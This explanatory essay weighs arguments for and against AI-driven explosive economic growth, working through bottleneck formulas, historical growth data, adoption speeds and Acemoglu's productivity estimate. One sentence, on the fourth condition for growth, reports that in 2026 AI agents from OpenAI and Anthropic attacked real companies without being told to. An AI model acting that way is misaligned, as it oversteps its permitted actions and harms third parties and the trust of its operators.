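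A simplified calculation shows how such a small share could be enough. Suppose AI does 13 per cent of the work everywhere and the number of AI workers rises by 10 per cent, giving every sector the equivalent of 1.3 per cent more labour. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' 2020 paper "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" implies that 1 per cent more research effort eventually improves computer chips by about 5 per cent and the productivity of the American economy as a whole by about a third of a per cent. If the figure for AI software is 1 per cent, the extra research eventually improves chips by 6.5 per cent and software by 1.3 per cent. Output rises by about 2 per cent, partly from the extra labour and partly from better technology and the equipment it pays for, so people can buy 2 per cent more chips. Together these gains support almost 10 per cent more AI workers, about the same as the initial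 increase. Each round would be weaker than the last if AI did a smaller share of the work, and stronger if it did a larger share.

More than half of that gain comes from better chips, because returns to chip research have diminished much more slowly than returns to other research. In the full model, automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods.

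Growth also rises sharply as the economy approaches the threshold. If each round of feedback returns half of the previous gain, an initial gain of 1 per cent adds up to 2 per cent. If each round returns nine tenths, the total is 10 per cent. In the model, AI has to do 8 per cent of tasks to double the long-run growth rate, and another 5 per cent to make growth explosive.

Just above the threshold, output might take many decades to diverge, according to Davidson, Halperin and colleagues. But in one rough calculation, which combines full automation of software research with a little automation elsewhere, the singularity arrives within six years.

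The low threshold depends heavily on how the model combines tasks. It uses a Cobb-Douglas function, in which 10 per cent more AI workers always add the same percentage to output, however many there already are. Enough AI can therefore make up for any shortage of human work. If some of the remaining human work consists of bottleneck tasks, extra AI workers add less and less, and growth fades. The paper acknowledges that bottlenecks matter but argues that AI could stay ahead of them by taking over new tasks quickly enough. The 13 per cent assumes an economy without bottlenecks, so it would be a mistake to watch for it in surveys of how much work AI does.

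Epoch AI's GATE model gives higher thresholds. *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth may exceed 20 per cent a year once AI does 30 per cent of economically useful tasks, but that growth above 30 per cent requires AI to do 50 to 70 per cent of them. Epoch has also reported 12 per cent growth with 40 per cent of tasks automated, so the results depend a good deal on the model's settings. GATE assumes that a single planner chooses how much the whole world invests. The planner's ideal investment in AI for 2025 was about $25 trillion, roughly a fifth of world output. According to Cunningham, Ege Erdil, the model's lead author, said he did not personally predict 30 per cent average growth in the United States over the next ten years.

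### Has growth sped up before?

Economic growth has sped up over the past few centuries, although people who find such numbers absurd usually have in mind the steady growth of the past century. According to *Eureka all day long* (2025), world output grew by about 0.1 per cent a year before 1700 and 0.5 per cent a year from then until 1820. The rate reached 1.9 per cent by the end of the nineteenth century and averaged 2.8 per cent in the twentieth. Tamay Besiroglu, who debated the economist Matt Clancy in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, called acceleration on roughly the scale that AI might bring "something of a historical norm".

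Michael Kremer offered an explanation in a 1993 paper covering a million years of population history. More people have more ideas, better technology feeds more people, and those people have still more ideas. If technology improves in proportion to the number of people, and population rises until it uses up the extra food, then a population twice as large grows twice as fast. Kremer found that this pattern fitted most of the record. He also compared regions that rising seas cut off from one another after the last ice age. By about 1500 the largest region, Eurasia and Africa, had the most advanced technology, followed in order by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania.

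The economist Robin Hanson's 2008 article "Economics of the Singularity" describes economic history as a series of jumps in the growth rate. Hanson estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Growth sped up about 280-fold in the first jump and 60-fold in the second. A third jump in that range would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson thought machine intelligence was the most likely cause of such a jump. But two jumps are far too few to show whether a third will happen or how large it would be.

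In 2020 David Roodman, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, fitted a faster-than-exponential curve with random shocks to estimates of world output over the past 12,000 years. In the median projection, output became infinite in 2047. He did not expect that to happen, but took the result as a sign that the long-run record does not point to stable growth.

The early figures behind all three arguments are weak. Nobody counted the world's population or output 2,000 years ago, so researchers estimate them from scattered tax records, archaeology and assumptions about how many people the land could feed. The increase in growth also looks different as a multiple than in percentage points. If growth was once 0.1 per cent, it has since multiplied by 28, but if it was 0.03 per cent, it has multiplied by more than 90. In both cases it rose by less than 3 percentage points, and the world economy's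 growth rate has never risen by 20 or 30 points.

Besiroglu points out that some countries have grown by 10 per cent a year. But those countries were catching up with richer ones and could import machines and methods that already existed, which the world as a whole cannot do.

The more serious difficulty is that growth stopped accelerating in the second half of the twentieth century. World output grew by about 5 per cent a year in the 1960s and has grown by closer to 3 per cent in recent decades. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, imagines an economist at the end of the 1960s predicting that growth in rich countries was about to double. The prediction would have looked reasonable, because far more people were going to university, computers were cutting the cost of calculation, and engineers were using computers to design better ones. But American growth slumped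 after 1970.

Those who expect explosive growth reply that one link in Kremer's loop broke. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* explains that from about 1880, higher output no longer led to more people, because richer families had fewer children. World population growth peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and is now below 1 per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue that AI would restore the link, because extra output could be spent on AI workers, which would expand the workforce much faster than raising children does.

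This lets the theory account for growth levelling off, but it also makes the past a weaker guide. If the loop has been broken for more than a century, extending the old curve is little help in predicting growth in 2047, and the forecast depends on whether AI can restore the link from extra output to extra workers. Adding researchers alone did not restart the loop. Bloom and colleagues found that American research effort rose more than twentyfold between the 1930s and the 2010s, while productivity growth did not speed up. For Kremer's loop to start again, extra output has to lead to extra workers in factories, hospitals and building sites as well as in laboratories.

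## The case that AI will advance fast and the economy slowly

AI can advance quickly in the laboratory without adding workers to hospitals and building sites, and some economists expect roughly this over the next decade or so. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), Ben Moll and Alex Imas describe themselves as "extremely bullish on AI" and think its capabilities are already exploding. But they consider economic growth above 10 per cent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and think 4 to 5 per cent, about twice the recent American rate, is a more reasonable baseline. They stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that they are not making a forecast, although Moll has bet $40,000 against explosive growth by 2033 (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026).

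They advise people to think about levels of income before growth rates. Someone who expects to be twice as rich in 15 years is predicting growth of 4.7 per cent a year. Growth of 16.6 per cent would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Growth also takes time to speed up, and each slow year at the start means later growth must be faster to reach the same level. If growth stays at 2 per cent for the first five years, doubling within 15 years takes about 6 per cent a year over the remaining ten, and a tenfold increase takes about 25 per cent. These calculations show how large a change a double-digit forecast implies, but people's disbelief is poor evidence against it, since few people in 1800 would have believed how rich their descendants would become.

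Some people inside the AI companies also expect the economy to change more slowly than the technology. Jack Clark of Anthropic, who co-wrote the September paper on an intelligence explosion, told NPR that AI will keep improving very fast but spread "more slowly" than most people assume (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*). The company's own model, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, reaches double-digit growth in only one of three scenarios, where AI does almost all knowledge work by itself, essentially no new jobs replace the old ones, and output grows by 15 per cent a year. In the middle scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, and the economy grows at twice its normal rate.

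Moll suspects that AI insiders extrapolate from their own industry to the whole economy, as German industrialists did in 2022 when they warned that losing Russian gas would be ruinous. Moll and other economists estimated at the time that a cut-off would reduce German output by 0.5 to 3 per cent. When the gas stopped, the economy did not collapse. The comparison is imperfect because Germany coped by replacing gas more easily than managers had expected, whereas the case against explosive growth depends on human work being hard to replace.

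### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas write that standard growth theory permits double-digit growth only if five assumptions all hold. One is that automation spreads through the whole economy, far faster than it ever has. Roofing and nursing are harder to automate than programming, which happens on a computer and gives quick feedback. Moll and Imas therefore reject the idea that AI is like a million extra workers. People would spread out across farms, hospitals and building sites, but copies of an AI system can do only the tasks it has mastered.

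For AI to change the economy quickly, people must also keep spending much of their income on whatever it automates. They may instead spend it on what Moll and Imas call messy jobs, services they want from a human, or things that depend on scarce physical inputs such as land.

Someone also has to buy the extra output, and firms have to expect those sales before they invest. The writer Martin Ford, quoted at length in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, a post on Imas's blog, argues that full automation would ruin mass-market firms because their workers are also their customers. But the income that once went to wages would go to the owners of chips and AI systems, who could spend it or build more data centres. Demand would fall short if they saved the money and nobody borrowed it to invest. Governments can respond with lower interest rates or payments to households, so weak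 demand seems more likely to interrupt a boom than to prevent one for 15 years. Nolan points out that Anthropic's model omits the problem of weak demand because it calculates output from supply alone.

The fourth assumption is that no AI-driven cyber incident destroys a lot of economic value. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked real companies without anyone telling them to, and Nolan thinks the loss of trust might slow adoption by itself.

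The last assumption is that AI will automate research and that technology will then improve explosively. Research outside computing often includes slow physical steps. A chemist with a thousand AI assistants still has to wait for a clinical trial, and a trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years.

The five requirements are linked, because AI that could quickly automate most of the economy could probably automate much of research too. Treating them as independent can therefore make the outcome look less likely than it is. If each had a 60 per cent chance, for example, that method would give only an 8 per cent chance of all five holding. Explosive technological progress is also not strictly necessary, since a fully automated economy could grow by 20 per cent a year through investment alone if its capital paid for itself quickly enough. The argument depends mostly on its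 assumptions about the speed of automation and about spending.

### Bottleneck tasks

A bottleneck task is one that AI cannot yet do and that limits total output however cheap the other tasks become. A restaurant with free ingredients and a robot kitchen can still serve only as many tables as its waiters can manage. The more easily the restaurant can use machines in place of waiters, for instance by letting customers order on a screen, the weaker this limit is.

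Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, here called s. At s = 0, a business needs all its tasks in fixed proportions. At higher values it can use more of a cheap task to make up for less of a scarce one. Suppose output depends on many equally important tasks:

output = (average of [amount of each task]^((s − 1)/s))^(s/(s − 1))

When s is below 1, the inner exponent is negative, so an unlimited amount of one task adds zero to the average instead of infinity. The scarce tasks therefore determine the result.

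Now let AI do a share a of the tasks for nothing and without limit, while everyone who used to do them moves to the remaining tasks. Each remaining task gets 1/(1 − a) times as many workers as before. Putting this into the formula gives the most that output can rise:

maximum output ÷ original output = (1 − a)^(−1/(1 − s))

If AI takes over 80 per cent of tasks and the workers move to the rest, each remaining task has five times as many people working on it. At s = 0, one task can't replace another, so output rises at most fivefold. At s = 0.5, the business can also partly replace the tasks people do with those AI does for free, which multiplies output by up to another five, for a ceiling of 25 times the original level.

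| Share of tasks that become free | Ceiling at s = 0 | At s = 0.3 | At s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.7 times | 4 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 10 times | 25 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 27 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 720 times | 10,000 times |

When s is about 0.6, the same formula gives the limits that Tadepalli calculated for AI research. At s = 1 the ceiling disappears, because enough of any one task can then make up for a shortage of the others. The model in which automating 13 per cent of tasks makes growth explode uses s = 1.

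The ceilings are generous in assuming that AI is free, although chips and electricity cost money, and that a redundant accountant can become an equally good electrician. But they leave out any improvement in how people do the remaining work.

### Why spending moves to what stays scarce

In the 1960s the economists William Baumol and William Bowen noticed that live music kept getting more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Performing a Beethoven string quartet takes as many players and as many minutes as it did in his day. But factories had become far more productive and paid higher wages, so orchestras had to pay more to keep their musicians. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it affects any service in which output per hour rises slowly.

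Baumol's cost disease holds back growth because each industry counts towards total growth in proportion to what people spend on it. An industry that accounts for 50 per cent of spending and grows by 30 per cent a year adds 15 percentage points to total growth. If falling prices shrink its share of spending to 5 per cent, the same 30 per cent growth adds only 1.5 points.

Whether the share of spending that goes to things AI can make shrinks as they get cheaper depends on the elasticity of substitution between them and the other things people buy. Suppose households spend half their income on things AI can make and half on things it cannot, and the price of the first half falls by 90 per cent. At an elasticity of 1, people buy ten times as much of the first half and still spend half their income on it. At 0.3, they buy more than before, but its share of their spending drops to about 17 per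 cent.

Farming followed this pattern. It employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2 per cent now, because people who can afford enough food spend their extra income on other things. Computers are a more recent example. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate that computers' share of American business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. It has since fallen to 3 per cent, even though computers are now far more common and powerful. Their price fell faster than their use grew, as one would expect with an elasticity below 1.

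In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects spending to move to a "relational sector", where customers pay partly for the person providing the service, who might be a therapist, a nursery teacher or a potter. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that this is because humans are naturally scarce. But customers have given up human service before when machines were cheaper or quicker. Few people miss lift operators, and most travellers now book their own flights. A preference for human service would slow growth a lot only if it extended well beyond the luxuries and care work where it is obvious today.

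Even if people did not mind being served by machines, physical inputs could become the bottleneck. An economy with every job automated would still need land, copper and energy, and spending would shift towards whichever of these fell in price most slowly.

### What seventy years of automation suggest

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford used a model of this kind to measure how much past automation contributed to American growth, and then to project future growth. In the model, either people or machines can do each task, and firms switch to machines when machines become cheaper. The main data cover private business from 1950 to 2023, with separate figures for farming, computers, motor vehicles, retail and software. Jones and Tonetti set s, the elasticity between tasks, at 0.3. Estimates of how easily capital replaces labour mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and in their model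 those estimates are an upper limit on s.

No statistical office records which tasks machines have taken over, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each industry and estimate which ones machines did in each decade, a method they call their "heroic measurement". By this estimate, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and have since taken over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. In the computer industry, the rate was 4.2 per cent a year.

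Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Most of the benefit of automation came from this difference. A firm gains little on the day it replaces a person with a machine that costs the same, but the machine keeps getting better. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while existing machines kept improving, total factor productivity growth would have been 87 per cent lower. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a February talk, puts automation's share of past growth at about half.

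These results depend heavily on the chatbot's judgements. When Jones and Tonetti halve its estimate of how fast automation spread, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business drops from 3.6 points to 0.1. Automation might then explain very little of past growth.

They first ask what would happen if some tasks became free and nothing else changed. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American output. If AI did everything software now does, at no cost and in unlimited amounts, output would rise by about 2 per cent at s = 0.5 and by less than 1 per cent at s = 0.3. Doing the same for all cognitive work, which they put at a third of output, would raise total output by only 18 per cent at s = 0.3. That is little more than one year's growth in Anthropic's extreme scenario.

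The 18 per cent figure is low partly because the calculation treats everyone whose work AI takes over as idle. If they all moved to the remaining human jobs and did them equally well, the same formula would give a rise of nearly 50 per cent. Extra investment and faster research would add more.

In the full model, automation also speeds up research, which produces better machines and so more automation. Jones and Tonetti run it with two sets of assumptions. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth rises to only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports that growth in this faster scenario reaches 13 per cent by 2040. Jones and Tonetti call the explosion "notably slow", but it would bring double-digit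 growth within 15 years, which Moll and Imas consider extremely unlikely.

Long-run growth depends on the tasks that machines are slowest to take over. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may go on calming confused dementia patients at night, or rewiring old houses, for at least several decades. If even 5 per cent of tasks always need a person, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, a rate that Jones and Tonetti estimate was close to zero in the past. This limit disappears if machines eventually take over every task.

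Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, presents the argument to a wider audience and calls the scarce tasks "weak links". In the version published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, he notes that desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s but have not made people 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone must decide which one. Jones still thinks that AI may speed up growth after 150 years at roughly 2 per cent, and that it will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) concludes from the article that AI will have a modest effect on growth in the medium term.

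Jones warns that weak links could also bring the dangers of AI sooner, because breaking one link can do great damage. In the formula, with s = 0.3, unlimited software would raise output by less than 1 per cent, but losing 90 per cent of today's software would cut output by about half until people found substitutes. A hacker with a powerful AI system could therefore do harm long before the same system made anyone much richer.

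### How fast automation would have to go

Output can grow fast even if it eventually reaches a ceiling. A fivefold rise in output over 40 years is growth of about 4 per cent a year, but over ten years it is more than 17 per cent. One of Erdil and Besiroglu's three reasons for expecting explosive growth is that rapid automation could produce a very large gain in a short period, even if some tasks were not automated.

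Under the bottleneck formula, if AI takes over a constant fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, the ceiling on output rises by about x/(1 − s) a year. The table applies this to the two historical automation rates that Jones and Tonetti measured and to a much faster one.

| Pace of automation | Time to automate 80% of today's human tasks | Growth at s = 0 | At s = 0.3 | At s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
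| American business since 1950 | 95 years | 1.7% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| American computer industry, 1987–2017 | 38 years | 4.3% | 6.2% | 8.8% |
| About a tenth of remaining tasks a year | 15 years | 11% | 17% | 24% |

At s = 0.3, growth of 10 per cent requires AI to take over nearly 7 per cent of the remaining human tasks every year. That is about four times the average pace of automation since 1950 and more than one and a half times the pace in computing. If nothing else speeds growth up, even the 4 to 5 per cent growth that Moll and Imas consider reasonable would require automation to be almost twice as fast as it has been since 1950.

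Bottlenecks alone therefore do not determine whether growth will be 4 per cent or 15. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links, but two people who agree on s can still forecast very different growth if they disagree about x. Bayesian Investor forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040 and attributes the difference from Jones to earlier automation. The value of s is also uncertain, because past estimates are based on machines that could do a narrow range of things, and a system that can redesign a whole workflow might allow substitutions that those machines did not.

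The same arithmetic applies to Epoch AI's result that growth may exceed 20 per cent a year once AI does 30 per cent of tasks. Under the bottleneck formula with s = 0.5, making 30 per cent of tasks free roughly doubles output, which equals about four years of growth at 20 per cent. For growth to stay that high, automation has to keep spreading to harder tasks, many of which need robots as well as software. Other sources of growth, such as investment in better machines, can extend the four years somewhat.

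### What GDP would miss

People's lives could change a lot even if gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces, grows slowly. GDP values most things at the price people pay. Suppose a family pays $60 a week for a maths tutor and then switches to a free AI tutor. The lessons drop out of GDP even if the child learns more. When the family spends the $60 on something else, GDP includes that purchase but not the AI tutoring.

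Statisticians can adjust for some improvements, such as a new computer that is faster than last year's model at the same price. They have more trouble with free services and with things that did not exist before. A cheap pill adds only its price to GDP, however many years of life it saves. Moll and Imas accept that GDP may not fully capture the benefits of AI, so their case against double-digit growth does not rule out a revolution in medicine or education.

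GDP can also make AI look more important than it yet is. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) warns that the figures include huge spending on data centres before anyone knows how much that equipment will improve other people's work. GDP counts the data centres as investment but may not count the AI systems they produce, because companies often record the cost of training those systems as a running expense.

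## The case that AI will spread like earlier technologies

Moll and Imas expect moderate growth largely because AI cannot yet do much of the economy's work. Others expect slow change even where AI can do the work, because people, firms and public institutions take decades to change how they operate. The best-known version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They also count major technologies such as electricity and the internet as normal. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan calls AI transformative, perhaps on the scale of electricity, but expects its effects to arrive over "decades, not months or years".

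Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to have slow effects even if it keeps improving rapidly. They found it strange that interest in their essay rose after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that a weak new model is no evidence for their view and that a breakthrough would be no evidence against it. Settling the matter therefore requires evidence about how people use AI and what they produce with it, rather than test scores.

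### From invention to reorganised work

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to economy into four stages. The table follows Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of new methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Products built on them | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps | Unreliability, and the work of fitting a general system to a particular job |
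| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Learning time and safety |
| Adaptation of work and institutions | Highly personalised products | Economic statistics | Reorganisation, laws and norms |

Once someone invents an AI system that can write hospital discharge letters, a software company has to connect it to patient records and keep those records private. Doctors then have to learn when its letters are wrong. The hospital gains most if it also changes who writes, checks and signs the letters, which may require the consent of insurers and regulators. If these four stages took one, two, four and ten years, inventing the system instantly would shorten the process only from 17 years to 16.

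The last stage is the hardest to predict, because it often requires many parties to agree. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the mid-twentieth century, although the costs of not modernising it are well known. Electrifying factories in the past also took decades, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work.

Narayanan and Kapoor also find that AI often speeds up parts of a job that aren't causing the delay. Computers have already made much office work faster, and the remaining delays often come from regulation or other things software can't change. In competitive fields, the extra output may cancel out. If both sides in a lawsuit can draft twice as many documents, neither gains an advantage and the judge has more to read.

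Slow adoption may also hold back invention. Narayanan argues that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades on real roads. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis on the blog Second Thoughts, takes this to mean that each advance must wait until people have widely deployed the previous one. It also suggests that an AI system trained to superhuman level in programming might gain general skills that transfer to other work with little extra feedback. Since programming supplies its own feedback, Narayanan's argument is stronger for sales or nursing than for AI research.

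### Passing the bar exam

AI systems can pass the US bar exam, but, as Narayanan points out, lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. They interview clients, find out what happened and judge which argument a particular court will accept. Researchers call this a problem of construct validity, meaning that a test may not measure what its users care about.

Another problem is reliability. An AI agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete a hundred-step job without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time. METR's usual time horizon measures the length of task that a system completes 50 per cent of the time. A payroll department needs the system to work nearly every time, so this measure is a poor guide to how long a task an employer could safely hand over. In a February 2026 essay on measuring this gap, listed in *At a glance*, Stephan Rabanser and his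 co-authors found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

Unreliable AI can still be useful when its mistakes are easy to spot. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend using it to find errors in other people's work. Their objection to benchmarks is good evidence that test scores overstate what AI can do in a job today, but it doesn't show that the gap between test scores and job performance will take decades to close.

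### Where mistakes are dangerous

AI spreads most slowly where an error can kill someone or send them to prison. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made by the American medical-records software company Epic. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what the doctor already knew.

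Hospitals and regulators respond to failures like this with trials, approvals and liability rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio, finds that medical AI that matches human diagnosis in research often needs another three to five years of approval, integration and training before doctors use it widely. By contrast, AI coding assistants became common among software developers within one to four years of release.

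Surveys that count any use of AI can hide how rarely people use it for riskier tasks. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors said they used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2024. Those figures are old for AI, and much of the economy is less dangerous than medicine. An advertising agency can use AI to write slogans without first proving that it is safe, so safety rules alone cannot slow AI's spread everywhere.

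### Whether AI removes the old obstacles

Electricity needed power stations and wiring, but people can use AI on phones and computers they already own. Anthropic (2025) attributes AI's fast early spread partly to this existing infrastructure and partly to people being able to type or speak to it without special training. At one elite college, 80 per cent of students adopted AI within two years of ChatGPT's release, and *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) suggests this was partly because it was free for them. But a bank clerk, unlike a student, may need permission from the bank's lawyers and security staff to start using it.

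In response, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that new AI features reach hundreds of millions of people almost at once, but they think this has probably made AI spread only slightly faster. In the 1990s, families tried the internet at work or at a friend's house while they waited for computers to become cheaper, so they had some practice by the time they bought a connection. AI users get access first and do all their learning afterwards, so adoption feels sudden even when most people decide against a particular use.

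The evidence offered that people are slow to learn to use AI also shows that adoption can speed up. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that "think" before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users chose them on any given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began switching to thinking automatically, because better product design had removed a barrier that looked like human habit.

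AI might also help with its own adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the argument that very capable systems could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems, while competition pushes firms to let them. This is plausible where firms lack technical skill, such as for connecting an old database to a new program, but less so where they need permission, because an AI system cannot approve itself as a medical device or accept legal liability for its own mistakes. New firms built around AI could avoid the habits of old ones, but they would still need the same licences.

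Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on AI come from outside the technology, so improving its design cannot remove them. They also note that OpenAI was sending engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers. OpenAI would have less need to do this if customers could put its products to use without help, although the example dates from 2025.

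Finally, AI improves while it spreads. Anthropic expects this to speed up adoption further, since each new version is useful for more things. Steam engines and computers also improved as they spread, but more slowly. But rapid improvement can also delay reorganisation. A firm that redesigns its work around this year's system may have to do it again next year, so some firms will prefer to wait.

Of the objections to their thesis, Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their position most on recursive self-improvement. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development within a few years, treats it as central to the dispute. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer him point by point and wrote that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, though they conceded in a footnote that it would make their whole thesis more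 likely to be wrong. By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan was telling machine-learning researchers to take it seriously. He now says that the framework holds "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs, but he still thinks that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work.

### Acemoglu's calculation

Daron Acemoglu reached a similarly cautious conclusion by a different method. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper he first circulated in 2024, estimates how much AI will add to total factor productivity over ten years. He relies on Hulten's theorem, which holds that a small cost saving in one part of the economy raises total productivity by that saving multiplied by the part's share of GDP. If AI cuts the cost of accounting by 10 per cent and accounting makes up 2 per cent of GDP, productivity rises by 0.2 per cent.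 For the whole economy the calculation is:

gain = share of tasks affected × average saving on labour × labour's share of the cost

Acemoglu starts with an estimate by researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania that AI could help with tasks worth about 20 per cent of GDP. A study of computer vision found that automation would pay for itself in only 23 per cent of the tasks where it was technically possible. Multiplying the two gives 4.6 per cent of tasks affected within ten years. For the saving on labour he uses 27 per cent, the average from two experiments, one on professional writing and one on customer support. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of these tasks, and his published result implies about 53 per cent:

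0.046 × 0.27 × 0.53 = 0.0066

In "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI", Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise productivity by 0.66 per cent over a decade, or less than 0.07 per cent a year. He then lowers the estimate to 0.53 per cent, because the experiments behind it covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Harder tasks, such as diagnosing an unusual cough, depend on context and have no clear measure of success. GDP would rise by more than productivity, roughly 1 to 1.6 per cent over the decade, because of extra investment.

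These inputs date from 2024 or earlier, and newer estimates are higher. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies the same framework but estimates that AI could substantially affect about 40 per cent of GDP. Penn Wharton expects labour savings to grow from 25 to 40 per cent over the coming decades. The table uses 40 per cent for both the share of GDP affected and the labour savings. The 50 per cent for tasks worth automating is illustrative and is about double Acemoglu's figure.

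| Change to Acemoglu's inputs | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66% |
| Exposed tasks: 20% → 40% of GDP | 1.3% |
| Share of these worth automating: 23% → 50% | 1.4% |
| Saving on labour: 27% → 40% | 1.0% |
| All three changes | 4.2% |
| All three, with every exposed task worth automating | 8.5% |

The 23 per cent figure is probably the most outdated input. It comes from vision systems that a firm had to build and train for one purpose, such as checking ingredients in a bakery, whereas one chatbot can help with thousands of tasks. But even the estimate in the bottom row is only about 0.8 percentage points of extra growth a year, well short of explosive growth. Penn Wharton, which assumes gradual adoption, projects a gain of 1.5 per cent by 2035.

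The method could hardly have predicted explosive growth. If AI did every job in the economy at no cost, the formula would put the gain at 53 per cent, or 4.3 per cent a year over ten years. The formula relies on Hulten's theorem, which is an approximation for small changes, so it does not apply to a gain that large. The method can show that a modest amount of automation has modest effects, but it cannot predict how much automation there will be.

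*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but excludes the most important channels. His formula counts only savings on existing tasks, so it leaves out new goods and faster research. This omission could matter more than any of the formula's inputs. If technology would otherwise improve by 1 per cent a year and AI made that a fifth faster, productivity would be about 2 per cent higher after ten years, three times his entire estimate.

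Acemoglu answered both points briefly in the paper. He thought large effects on science were unlikely within ten years, and warned that some new AI products, such as manipulative advertising, would raise GDP while making people worse off. In 2026 he still doubted that artificial general intelligence was near, but that is a judgement about AI research that the formula neither supports nor contradicts.

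The task count can also overstate AI's effect. Radiologists are still in demand, and Narayanan says this doesn't seem to be because they outperform AI at any identified skill. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. If so, a firm can automate many of a job's tasks and still need the worker.

### The cost of checking

A technology can also spread widely but raise productivity growth only briefly, and Krugman stresses that computers and the internet did so. Robert Gordon of Northwestern University had made the same point as part of a larger argument in his 2016 book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*. He wrote that electricity, the combustion engine and running water changed almost every part of daily life, while computers mainly changed entertainment, communication and office work. The book came out six years before ChatGPT, so it is an earlier example of the kind of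 doubts raised about AI, not an assessment of today's AI.

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, thinks AI may raise productivity less than computers did. Computers and the internet made it faster to calculate and to find information. A spreadsheet given bad numbers returns bad results, and a search engine may find irrelevant sources, but neither makes things up. AI produces the finished text or code itself, and its mistakes can look right. Someone has to check it, and the checker needs much of the expertise that AI was supposed to replace.

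Frey calls the time spent checking AI's work the "verification tax". Suppose a lawyer takes ten hours to write a brief, AI drafts one in minutes, and checking it takes four hours. The lawyer now produces two and a half times as much per hour. A faster AI system would barely raise that figure, because checking takes up nearly all the remaining time. If checking took twelve hours, the lawyer would finish sooner without AI. Skipping the check is risky. In April 2026, the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to answer for a court filing with fabricated citations, which the opposing lawyers had found.

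Studies have found different effects of AI on productivity. In one, an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support workers, whose tasks were standardised and whose answers were easy to judge, by about 14 per cent on average. In a METR trial, experienced programmers working on their own projects took about 19 per cent longer with AI, partly because they spent time reviewing and correcting its code. That trial used tools from early 2025, which are a poor guide to the tools programmers use now.

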